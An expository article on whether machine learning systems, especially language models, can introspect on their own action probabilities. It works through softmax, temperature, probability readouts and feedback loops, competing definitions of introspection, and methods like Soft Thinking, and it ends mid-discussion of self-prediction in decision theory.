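# Can a learning system read its own probabilities? Introspective access and what it reveals about decisions

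## What are a system's own probabilities, and what would count as reading them?

Many machine learning systems choose their actions partly by chance. A program trained to play poker, or a language model writing a reply one word at a time, first computes a probability for each option and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities exist briefly inside the machine, and an engineer with access to the program can print them. That doesn't show whether the system itself can use them or describe them correctly when asked.

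Engineers are interested in the question because they would like a model to report how close a decision was. Decision theorists, who study what it is rational to choose, disagree about whether an agent can treat its own upcoming choice like any other uncertain event. The question is also related to a much older dispute in the philosophy of mind about how people know their own minds.

### From scores to a choice

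A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Researchers write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. The notation comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and reward. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models, where the situation is all the text so far and an action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, puts the usual vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, though an example with three is enough to show the arithmetic.

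Suppose a system must choose among A, B and C. Its network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each option: 1.95 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. Logits can be negative and need not add up to 1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Here the results are about 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

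Adding 5 to all three logits would not change those probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. A system that could observe only the logit of A would therefore need the other two to work out the probability of A.

A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks an action. It can take the most likely one, which engineers call greedy decoding and which involves no chance, or it can sample. Hydari and Iqbal describe sampling as a lookup on the line from 0 to 1, where A covers the stretch up to 0.7, B the stretch from 0.7 to 0.9, and C the rest. The decoder draws a pseudo-random number, and if that number is 0.83, the system does B. In the long run the system does something other than A three times in ten, and any one outcome reveals very little about the probabilities behind it.

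The decoder can also reshape the odds before it draws. It divides every logit by a number called the temperature, T, so that the full rule reads

π(a|s) = exp(z_a / T) / Σ_b exp(z_b / T)

where z_a is the logit of action a and the sum runs over all the actions. In the example, T = 2 replaces the weights 7, 2 and 1 by their square roots, and T = 0.5 replaces them by their squares.

| Temperature | A | B | C |
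|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

A high temperature T flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it, but neither changes how the options rank by probability. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

"The system's own probabilities" can therefore mean either the probabilities implied by the network's scores or those the decoder uses to pick a token. The network produces the same logits whatever the temperature, and the decoder divides them by the temperature afterwards. If an operator sets T to 0.5, the network's scores still correspond to 0.70 for A, but the decoder picks A with probability 0.91. The network has no direct way to tell which decoding settings are in use, a point Comșa and Shanahan (2025) make about temperature in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*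 Other common adjustments, such as discarding all but the few most likely tokens before the draw, also happen outside the network.

A second ambiguity arises because many language models write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before answering. A model might reason its way to A in seven runs out of ten and to something else in the other three. Each time it reaches A, it gives the final token, the letter A, a probability of 0.99. But the probability of the answer, measured from when the question arrives, is 0.7. No single step of the computation contains that 0.7, because it is a sum over all the ways the reasoning could have gone. Naphade and colleagues have to estimate such probabilities from outside, by running a model ten times on the same dilemma and averaging.

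### What a language model carries from one token to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Attention lets the computation at one position use activations from earlier positions. At the last position, the model multiplies the final layer's output by a large table of learned weights to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The decoder selects a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

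Two kinds of information pass from one cycle to the next: the selected token and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from every earlier position for later positions to use through attention. The finished distribution ordinarily isn't passed on. If the decoder drew token B at a probability of 0.2, the next cycle receives the same token as it would if B's probability had been 0.99 or a user had typed it.

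Some information about the probabilities can remain after B is drawn. The cached activations at the position before B come from the computation that favoured A. The model produced them before the draw, so any information they contain about a leaning towards A is still there afterwards. A later position can attend to both that information and B.

However, information moves only upwards through the layers and forwards through the text, so what the network computes near the top at one position is available to later positions only near the top, where few layers remain to turn it into words. The top layer's output, which produces the logits, does not enter the cache; the closest thing in the cache comes from one layer earlier. To recover "0.2 for B", a later position would have to complete the missing calculation or hold a simpler summary of it.

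A model might also find the right probability without consulting the cache or any other trace of the original event. The earlier text is still in its context, so it could recompute what it would do with that text. This could work because, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, the network's computation is deterministic for fixed weights and a fixed text under controlled conditions; chance enters when an output is sampled.

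The architecture therefore permits access but does not guarantee it, and ordinary training gives little reason to expect it. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, notes that models never observe their own internal states during training and so can learn only implicit associations with them. A model is not corrected for misreporting a probability, because nobody has asked it for one and compared the answer with the logits. Geiping trains models on questions about their internal states, including what probability the model assigned, at a given token, to the token that came next. He reports that models can learn to answer several such questions without losing other abilities. This is good evidence that the information is accessible to models, but it does not settle whether a model without such training ever uses it.

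### Acting from a probability, and three ways of finding it out

A system can be related to its own action probabilities in several ways, and much confusion in this field comes from mistaking evidence of one relation for evidence of another.

Every system that samples acts from a probability, even a biased roulette wheel. The fact that 0.7 governs what a system does is no sign that the system represents 0.7 as a fact about itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give the example of a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It relies on its hidden activations, but no one takes this to show that it introspects on them. They also borrow a distinction from programming between ordinary programs, which use the values in their memory, and "reflective" programs, which can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

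Designers can give the system its probabilities through a signal called a readout. This might be the line "A 0.70, B 0.20, C 0.10" appended to its next input, or the same three numbers fed directly into the network. Current language models ordinarily run without a readout, but it is clear how to build one. The system needs only the ability to take in a number, just as a patient can read a thermometer without special insight.

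A system can also infer the probability from a record of its past behaviour. If it has faced the same question ten times and answered A on seven of them, 0.7 is a sensible estimate, with a typical error of about 0.14. With a hundred trials, the error falls to about 0.05. The method works for anything that leaves a record, and anyone with the same record would reach the same estimate.

A system reports its probability from the inside when the computation that produced a probability of 0.7, or some lasting trace of that computation, causes the system to state that the probability was 0.7, without reading the number from a display or record. People usually mean this when they ask whether a model "knows" how sure it was.

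All three ways of finding out can produce the same sentence. Ackerman, in the forum post *Introspection in LLMs*, therefore requires that introspection be possible within a single pass through the network, before the model outputs any token. He argues that once the model's own tokens re-enter its input, direct knowledge of an internal state becomes hard to distinguish from a conclusion drawn from the output. His own experiments test whether a model can use an internal state, without asking the model to describe it. They let the model skip questions and check whether it skips the ones it is unsure of.

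### What counts as introspection

Introspection, broadly, is forming a correct belief or report about one's own internal state through a process that depends on that state. Philosophers have often also required privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself walk to the fridge, but other people can't tell without watching you. A rival tradition, which Comșa and Shanahan trace through several decades of psychology and philosophy, holds that people understand themselves largely as they understand others, by interpreting behaviour. The same dispute has arisen over language models.

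Suppose a language model is given a question with three options, A, B and C. At temperature 1, its policy assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the decoder samples A. When someone asks the model how likely that answer was, it outputs, "I was 70% likely to answer A." The figure is correct, but is the report introspective?

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspection if a causal process links the internal state to the report. They call this definition lightweight, and it leaves out immediacy and privileged access because both are contested even for humans. A model that attaches "70%" to every answer doesn't meet the definition, because nothing about the particular decision caused the number, but a model that reports 70% after counting seven As among its ten earlier answers does, because its policy produced the As and the As produced the report. In their preferred example,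 a model also infers an internal state from its output, judging its temperature setting from the style of a sentence it has just written.

A readout also meets the definition. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that such cases show the definition is too generous. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly say that he has a fever, and the fever caused his statement, but nobody would call it introspection. They propose that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Their reason is practical, since the model's testimony adds nothing if an outsider can do as well from the same text.

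On this account, one can judge the 70% sentence only by collecting many like it and checking whether the model's figures are more accurate than an outsider's. A tally of past answers fails this test because an outsider could make the same tally. The result therefore depends on who the outsider is. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compare a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a different model of similar ability. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that two such models may differ in many ways unrelated to self-knowledge. They compare a model with near-twins, some of which differ from it only in the random seed used in training. If a twin's "70%" fits the first model's probabilities as well as the first model's own "70%" does, the report reflects what models of that kind tend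 to do. Belinda Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, adds that the outsider must have the same resources as the model, both in training and when answering, along with the model's inputs and outputs.

The demand for privileged access also has a weakness: it restricts who can get the information and with how much computation, but not how they get it. If a readout is wired so that only the system receives it, the system will do better than any outsider using the same amount of computation. It then meets the definition of introspection, although it is still reading an instrument, as one would read a thermometer. Song and colleagues note a related problem. A model with a quick shortcut to the value of one neuron would qualify, against most people's intuition. They suggest that one could exclude states that are too "low level", and an action probability might well be such a state. They do not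 say where to draw the line, and it is hard to see where it should go.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet. They concern how the model arrives at the description.

- Accuracy: the description is correct. In this case the probability really was 0.7.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the thing described, so that if the probability had been 0.4, the model would have reported something near 40%. Lindsey's example of a true but ungrounded statement is a model describing itself as a transformer because its training taught it to.
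- Internality: the influence does not pass through the model's sampled outputs. This excludes the tally, and it excludes a model that infers its confidence from the firm tone of its own answer.
- Metacognitive representation: the network registers the fact about itself before or while reporting it, and the report is more than a direct translation of the state into language.

Lindsey tests grounding by altering the model's activations directly, a method known as concept injection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same four criteria, one at a time, to its own task, so they are arguably the field's working standard.

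The readout is also hard to classify under Lindsey's definition of internality. It meets the definition because it does not pass through sampled outputs, but it leaves the network and comes back in, so it would not normally be called "internal." Lindsey was writing about models without readouts, so he did not need to decide whether one counts.

Lindsey illustrates metacognitive representation with a hypothetical case in which an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to output the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and completes the sentence with the stimulated word. The sentence is true and the state caused it, but nothing in the model had registered a thought about love before the word came out. A report of "70%" could arise in a similar way. A strong pull towards A might raise the chance of large numbers in the next sentence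 without the network ever representing that it leaned towards A. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments offer only indirect evidence on this criterion.

Singh and colleagues doubt that any record of correct answers could settle whether a system is reading its own states. They require what they call second-order computation: the system must have representations that are about its other representations. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity crosses a threshold would detect tampering reliably, but it would not be monitoring in the relevant sense. Similarly, a circuit could emit "70%" whenever a certain activation falls within a certain band. Its reports would be accurate, grounded and internal, and might well be more accurate than any outside observer's. Such a circuit would be good enough for an engineer who only wants the number, but the criterion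 matters to someone who wants to use the number to support a claim about self-awareness.

Naphade and colleagues give a formal definition. Let f be any function that extracts something from a policy π in a situation s, such as the second word of the reply or the probability of A. A model is f-introspective if it can directly compute f(π, s) with high accuracy, where "directly" means without writing out any reasoning first. Because the definition applies to one function at a time, a model may be f-introspective about its second word but not its probabilities, and we don't have to settle whether it introspects in general. They use a separate term, mechanistic introspection, for cases where f also takes the model's parameters as input, as when a model predicts its own internal activations.

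If f returns the probability of A, a model is f-introspective if it immediately gives an accurate answer, such as "70%", and does comparably well across many questions. This condition concerns only accuracy, so a model that guesses well from general knowledge of how language models answer would also meet it. Naphade and colleagues guard against this by testing whether other models can predict the same thing equally well. If f instead returns a single draw from the policy, every model is f-introspective merely by answering, and acting from a probability counts as a kind of self-knowledge.

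The formal definition and Lindsey's differ over the word "was". Suppose an experimenter disturbs the activations at the moment of choice, so that the probability of A falls from 70% to 40% on this one occasion, but leaves the weights and the text alone. A model that recalculates from the text what it would do still outputs 70%, which is right about its policy but wrong about the event. A model that draws on a trace of the event outputs 40%, and only this second model meets the grounding criterion. Singh and colleagues similarly hold that a model that predicts itself by rerunning its own computation may have privileged access but has not shown that it represents its own states. Li also excludes a model that merely simulates itself and observes the result, since an outsider could run the same simulation.

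Geiping would exclude the 70% sentence from this argument. He classes questions about token probabilities as proprioception, after the bodily sense that tells people where their limbs are. He requires that the state exist independently of the report, that the text not reveal it, and that the report change when the state changes naturally. These conditions resemble grounding and internality but omit metacognitive representation. They give him a question with a known answer, which an observer can check against the logits.

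*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) criticizes researchers for redefining "introspection" in technical terms while keeping the psychological force of the ordinary word. The criticism is partly fair, although Lindsey warns that the abilities he describes may lack the philosophical significance they have in humans, and Comșa and Shanahan chose "internal states" over "mental states" to avoid implying consciousness. Anyone who reads a headline saying that a model can introspect needs to know which definition the research used, because under one of them a tally of ten earlier answers is enough to count as introspection.

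## What happens when a system is given its own action probabilities as an input?

Suppose engineers add a readout to the system that chooses among A, B and C with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The easy way is to delay the readout by one step. The network computes the three probabilities, the decoder draws an action, and at the next step the network receives the probabilities along with its other observations. This isn't circular, because the probabilities were final before the network received them. But if the situation has changed since then, they describe a choice the system no longer faces. Engineers can avoid this problem by running the network twice on the same situation, the second time with the first run's probabilities as an extra input. But the second run produces its own probabilities, which may differ from the ones it received.

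A readout of the current step's probabilities is harder to build, because the network must receive the numbers before it has produced them. With two actions, let p be the displayed probability of action A, and let f(p) be the probability of A that the network produces after receiving p. The readout is accurate only if f(p) = p, meaning that the network's output matches the number it was shown. A value of p that meets this condition is called a fixed point.

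If small changes in p make only small changes in f(p), there is at least one such value. The curve of f can't start below 0 or end above 1, so it must meet the line where output equals input somewhere between p = 0 and p = 1. A rule with a sudden jump may have no fixed point. Suppose a system does A when the displayed probability of A is 0.5 or less, and does B otherwise. If the display reads 0.3, the system will certainly do A, so the display should have read 1. If it reads 1, the system will certainly do B, so it should have read 0.

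This is a version of the liar paradox, which comes up in theoretical work on agents that reason about each other. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that answer whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is higher than some number. A program can use the oracle to check its own probabilities. The usual way to avoid the paradox is to let the oracle answer at random when the probability exactly equals the number. Suppose a program checks whether its probability of doing A is above 0.5, then does B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. If the oracle returns each answer half the time, the program does A half the time, so the probability is exactly 0.5 and the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Algorithms that use beliefs about their own output, such as those in Garrabrant's *What would I do*, involve a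 similar loop.

An engineer without an oracle would start with a guess at the action probabilities, run the network on it, feed the resulting probabilities back in, and repeat until they stopped changing. Each round requires a full run of the network, and the probabilities may never stop changing.

### What a readout adds

A readout of a network's own probabilities adds no information about the world. The network computed them from its input and weights, so anyone with both and enough time could calculate them too. If the network is judging from a description whether a mushroom is poisonous, the readout contains nothing about the mushroom that wasn't already in the description or the weights.

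A readout of its own probabilities can give a system information about how it is being run. If taken after the temperature adjustment, the readout reflects decoding settings that the network otherwise has no direct way to detect. It also preserves the figures from the actual run, which the system might not reproduce exactly if it recalculated them later. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the same prompt can yield slightly different token probabilities from one run to the next, even before sampling, because of factors such as numerical precision and the other requests processed in the same batch.

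A readout of its own action probabilities helps a network mainly by saving computation. The probabilities enter at the first layer already computed, so every layer can use them, not just the few near the top. The network still has to learn how to use them during training.

A readout can be more useful to a part of the system that has no model of the weights. The forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes hypothetical robots with two modules: an "epistemic module" that holds the robot's beliefs, and a "decision module" that combines those beliefs with the robot's preferences to value each action. The epistemic module has no information about the preferences and cannot observe the decision module. Some of the robots like smoking and others don't, and each acts on its preference without any belief about which kind of robot it is. The post describes this as a bad design, but not an unrealistic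 extrapolation of current AI systems. If the decision module sent the epistemic module the message "smoke, 0.9", the robot could work out which kind it is, provided that robots of the other kind rarely produce such a number.

Engineers already build systems with a similar division. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes a separate monitor that uses summaries of a language model's token probabilities to assess whether an agent is likely to fail. The paper treats the summaries as clues rather than as chances of success, because a model may give a high probability to fluent text that is wrong. The same caution applies to any readout, since "A, 0.7" gives only the chance that the system will do A, which may still be a mistake.

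The monitor must also account for length, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A hundred-token answer with a probability of 0.99 per token has an overall probability of about 0.37. A ten-token answer at 0.9 per token has nearly the same overall probability, about 0.35, even though the model assigned a much lower probability to each token. Engineers commonly correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities.

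### Scaled and incomplete readouts

A designer might alter the probabilities before passing them to the system, for example by halving 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to get 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. The system can undo this on its own because the probabilities of all the options must add up to 1. The halved numbers add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 restores the originals.

If the readout shows only the number for A, the sum is missing, so the method fails. A reading of 0.35 could be the true probability, half of a true probability of 0.7, or 40% of one of 0.875. A record of behaviour can narrow this down. If the system does A in 70 of 100 such cases, the true probability is probably between 0.65 and 0.75, so the scale is probably between about 0.47 and 0.54.

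The method also fails if the list is incomplete and the system has no way to tell. *Certain but not Probable* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek gave API users the log-probabilities (natural logarithms of the probabilities) of only the 20 most likely tokens. If the probabilities on such a list add up to 0.5, they may be accurate, with the other half spread over omitted tokens. Dividing by 0.5 would then wrongly double each one.

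An unknown temperature is a worse problem, because it can't be detected from the sum of the probabilities. If the readout shows 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, these could be the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after the decoder applied a temperature of 0.5. They could equally be the unmodified output of a network whose logits are twice as far apart. For any temperature, some set of logits would produce exactly these numbers, so the temperature can't be determined from a single distribution.

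The system can work out the temperature if it also has the original probabilities for even one occasion, because it can compare the ratios. The original odds of A against B were 0.7 to 0.2, or 3.5 to 1, and the displayed odds, before rounding, are 12.25 to 1. Since 12.25 is 3.5 squared, the temperature was 0.5. The system can then correct every later readout, as long as nobody changes the temperature.

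Exact probabilities don't show the overall level of the logits they were computed from. *INSIGHT* (2025), a paper on robots that ask for help when their control model is uncertain, relays the criticism that softmax discards the "raw evidence" in the logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, though on this view the larger logits indicate more evidence. A method called LogTokU therefore uses the logits to try to separate uncertainty due to ambiguous data from uncertainty due to gaps in the model's knowledge. But the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities and gives the overall level of the logits no fixed meaning, so whether that level carries useful information has to be checked for each model.

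Halving the probabilities or applying a temperature doesn't change the order of the actions, so a system that uses the readout only to find its most likely action is unaffected. A system that compares the readout with a fixed threshold can make serious mistakes. Suppose it asks a human for help whenever its top probability is below 0.6, and its actual top probability is 0.7. With an accurate readout, it would act alone. With halved probabilities, it would always ask, because none can exceed 0.5. With a temperature of 2, it would ask in this case because the readout would be 0.52.

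Changing the temperature can reverse which of two decisions looks closer, which multiplying every readout by the same positive number cannot do. For example, a decision with probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 has a higher top probability than one with 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the first decision's top probability falls to 0.47, while the second's falls only to 0.52.

Entropy, a common measure of how spread out a distribution is, has the same weakness. The formula is

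H = −Σ p log p

with the sum running over all the options. It is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 it is 0.80. The same logits give 0.35 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.02 at a temperature of 2, so any rule that treats low entropy as confidence works only for the temperature at which someone tuned it.

### When the readout changes the choice

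The scale of a readout can also affect what the system does over time, as the following hypothetical example illustrates.

A system repeatedly faces the same choice between A and B and has no other reason to prefer either. Let p be its current probability of doing A. The readout shows how far p is from an even split, p − 0.5, multiplied by a scale. The network multiplies what it receives by a learned weight and uses the result as the logit of A, with the logit of B held at 0. Writing k for the scale times the weight, the next probability of A is

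p(next) = σ(k(p − 0.5)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the two-option case of softmax. A positive k strengthens the system's existing inclination, and a negative k weakens it. If the system starts with a slight lean towards A (p = 0.60), the next five rounds go as follows.

| k | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
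| 6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| −6 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.12 | alternates between 0.07 and 0.93 |

The behaviour changes at k = 4 and k = −4. Near 0.5, σ rises by about a quarter of any small increase in its input, so each round multiplies the distance from 0.5 by about k/4. When k is between −4 and 4, the distance shrinks and the system settles at 0.5. Above 4, the distance grows until the curve of σ flattens out, and the system settles at about 0.93, or at about 0.07 if it started below 0.5. Below −4, the distance also grows, but the probability moves to the other side of 0.5 every round.

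Suppose training has left the network with a weight of 3. With a scale of 1, k is 3 and the system stays undecided. If an engineer doubles the scale and changes nothing else, k becomes 6 and the system commits to whichever action it slightly favoured, even though it has learned nothing new about A or B. Further training could cancel the change by lowering the weight to 1.5, so the danger is in changing the scale of a readout after the weights are fixed.

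Most systems have some reason to prefer one action. Suppose the merits of the case add 0.2 to the logit of A, which without feedback would give A a probability of 0.55. With k at 3, the probability settles at about 0.67. With k at 6, it settles at about 0.95 if the system starts from an even split. But if A starts with a probability of 0.2, it ends at about 0.10, so the system usually chooses the other action even though the merits favor A.

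The example also shows how a delayed readout differs from a simultaneous one. At k = −6 the only fixed point is 0.5, so a readout of the current step would have to show 0.5. A system that receives the previous step's probability instead swings from one side of 0.5 to the other and never reaches it. At k = 6 there are three fixed points, at about 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93. A readout showing any of them would be truthful, so the designers would need another rule to choose among them.

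A brief search turned up no published proposal or experiment in which an agent observes a scaled copy of its own action probabilities and acts on it, though such work may exist. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues describe a framework that would allow this. Their "extended environments" can simulate the agent and base what they show it on how it would behave in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent can do well on average across many such environments only if it reflects on itself. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) give agents in simple grid worlds a signal about a different internal state. A statistical model infers a "pain-belief" from what the agent observes, and this feeds into the agent's reward.

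### Probabilities that training algorithms use

Many learning systems already record their own action probabilities for later use, usually by the training algorithm. The algorithm uses them because training changes the policy, so past experience no longer reflects how the policy would act now.

Suppose the system did B when B had a probability of 0.2, and the policy now gives B 0.3. Experiences like this one would now turn up one and a half times as often, so the algorithm multiplies the old experience by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. This ratio is an importance weight, and the algorithm can't compute it without the old 0.2. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, set out the version common in reinforcement learning for language models, where training aims to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

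min(r × Adv, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Adv)

Here r is the importance weight, Adv (the "advantage") estimates how much better the action turned out than expected, and the clip function keeps r within ε of 1. With ε = 0.2, r = 1.5 and an advantage of 1, the formula gives 1.2, and raising B's probability further would not increase that value, so the algorithm stops pushing the probability up from this experience. With an advantage of −1 the formula gives −1.5, and lowering the probability would increase that value, so the algorithm still pushes it down.

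Companies use recorded probabilities, which statisticians call logged propensities, to estimate a new policy's results without trying it out. Suppose a website showed article A, B or C to 1,000 visitors with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It showed A 700 times and got 70 clicks, B 200 times and got 30, and C 100 times and got 5. The website can estimate its clicks under probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 by multiplying each article's clicks by its new probability divided by its old one. The multipliers are 0.2/0.7 for A, 0.5/0.2 for B and 0.3/0.1 for C, so the estimate is 20 + 75 + 15 = 110 clicks, or 11% of visitors.

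A scaling error would also affect this estimate. If the log recorded each probability at half its true value, every weight would double and the estimate would be 22%. The analyst could catch this because the weights would average 2 instead of about 1, and dividing the estimate by that average would restore 11%. If the log recorded the probabilities at a temperature of 2, the same correction would give 11.3%, which is a small error in this case but one that no constant factor removes.

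In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the rule that turns experience into changes in the policy. In one line of research, a neural network learns that rule instead. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh and colleagues trained a network whose inputs included the reward and π(a|s), the probability the policy gave to the chosen action. The network's output specified how to change the policy. Its successor, DiscoRL (2025), also takes the agent's policy as an input, along with its predictions and rewards, and produces training targets for the agent. The rule it discovered beat existing hand-written rules on a standard set of Atari games.

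These are the clearest cases of a neural network that receives and uses a policy's action probabilities. But it is separate from the network that acts, and it influences that network only by changing its weights.

Other methods give training or decoding software a summary of the distribution. *ARES* (2025) uses a model's token entropy during training as a signal of "reasoning hesitation", and stresses that entropy is a property of the distribution, not of the token the decoder drew. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) needs no training and favours reasoning steps with high "self-certainty", a measure of how far the token probabilities are from an even spread. In several cases this matched or beat majority voting over a similar number of sampled answers. In both methods, the language model produces the probabilities and other software acts on them.

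### Feeding the distribution back into a language model

*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the literal case, because the model receives the probabilities it produced. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinarily, it draws one token and takes that token's embedding as its next input. *Soft Thinking* skips the draw and mixes the embeddings in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. If tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the next input is 0.7 times the embedding of A plus 0.2 times that of B plus 0.1 times that of C. The model does this only while reasoning and writes its final answer in ordinary tokens.

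The method was meant to let the model follow several lines of reasoning at once. There are far too many chains of reasoning to add up their probabilities one by one, so Zhang and colleagues present their method as an approximation to that sum, in which one mixed input replaces all the possible tokens at each step. The approximation would be exact only if the model's response to a mixture of tokens were the same mixture of its responses to the separate tokens.

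The mixture is a somewhat altered version of the model's probabilities. The software drops unlikely tokens, keeps between 5 and 30 of the rest, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The experiments also use a temperature of 0.6, which presumably sharpens the mixture.

A second component, called Cold Stop, measures the entropy of the distribution. When entropy stays below a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps (128 to 1,024 in the experiments), the software ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. Models were not trained on mixed inputs, and they tend to repeat themselves without this control.

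Zhang and colleagues tested three open models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. Average accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.3% for QwQ-32B, from 81.3% to 83.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and from 81.3% to 82.4% for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Correct solutions were 12% to 22% shorter. Accuracy on programming tasks rose by less than one percentage point. The reported figures come from the best-performing Cold Stop settings, so they overstate the method's benefit.

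The paper's component tests raise a further doubt. With QwQ-32B on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Soft Thinking scored 83.3% with Cold Stop and 73.3% without it, compared with 76.9% for ordinary sampling. On a set of programming problems, it scored 62.7% with Cold Stop and 57.0% without it, compared with 62.0% for ordinary sampling. On both tests, the mixed inputs alone did worse than ordinary tokens, and Soft Thinking did better only when separate software monitored the entropy.

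The model's accuracy depends on the proportions in the mixture. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the weighted mixture with a plain average of the five most likely tokens' embeddings, accuracy on the AIME fell to 6.7%. An equal mixture doesn't indicate which token the model had given the highest probability.

Wu and colleagues later ran the Soft Thinking code on eight benchmarks with three 32-billion-parameter models, two of which were used in the original tests. Plain Soft Thinking scored lower on average than ordinary sampling with all three models. Wu and colleagues do not mention using Cold Stop. If they left it out, that may explain part of the difference from the original results.

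| Model | Ordinary sampling | Plain Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

To find out why, they looked at nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B. At steps of interest, they ran the model three times: with the full mixture of tokens, with only the most likely token, and with only the second most likely. The full mixture produced almost the same next-token probabilities as the most likely token alone, but often completely different ones from the second most likely token alone.

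They then built mixtures of two tokens by hand, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and examined the model layer by layer. Both continuations were present in the first two or three layers, but the 0.6 token's continuation dominated by the later layers. The model therefore processed a nearly even split much as if the 0.6 token had already been chosen.

Over many steps this produces a feedback loop, which Wu and colleagues call the "Greedy Pitfall". The model follows its most likely token, which makes the same line of reasoning more likely at the next step, and the resulting text resembles greedy decoding. This is similar to the two-action example with a high k, except that the situation changes at every step and the amplification happens in the model's own layers.

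Wu and colleagues' remedy was to make the readout less accurate. They added random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the log-probabilities, then applied softmax at a temperature of 0.5 to get the mixture weights. The noise sometimes gives the second or third most likely token the largest weight. On average, this version beat ordinary sampling for all three models, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Those margins are small, and they had tried seven temperatures before settling on 0.5.

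Mixture of Inputs, another 2025 method that Wu and colleagues group with Soft Thinking, samples a token as usual and then blends it with the distribution it came from. The next input then reflects both the token the model chose and the others it might have chosen, which makes it more like a readout in the strict sense. Wu and colleagues did not test this method in their experiments.

Noise also solves a training problem. Plain Soft Thinking reasons deterministically, so its reasoning steps lack the probabilities needed to compute an importance weight. Gumbel noise gives each possible mixture a probability density, so the training algorithm can again divide the new density by the old one. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses Gumbel noise to train models on such mixtures by reinforcement learning, and cautions that models cannot interpret all possible mixtures equally well.

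## Can a system hold probabilities about a choice it has not yet made?

The systems described so far receive probabilities that some computation has already produced. It is less clear whether an agent can hold probabilities about a choice it is still making. An observer may think the agent is 70% likely to choose A, but philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether the agent can think so too.

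The disputed number is a credence, or degree of belief, not the action probability itself. A system that trusted an accurate readout of 0.7 for A would have a credence of 0.7 that it will do A. If deliberating agents can't have such credences, they can't believe a readout of their current choice.

### Betting on one's own act

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that an agent should assign no probabilities to the options it is choosing among. Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, calls this view the strong thesis. The weak thesis rules out only probabilities of 0 and 1. Under both theses, other people can still predict the agent's choice, and Levi also allows agents to predict their own later choices.

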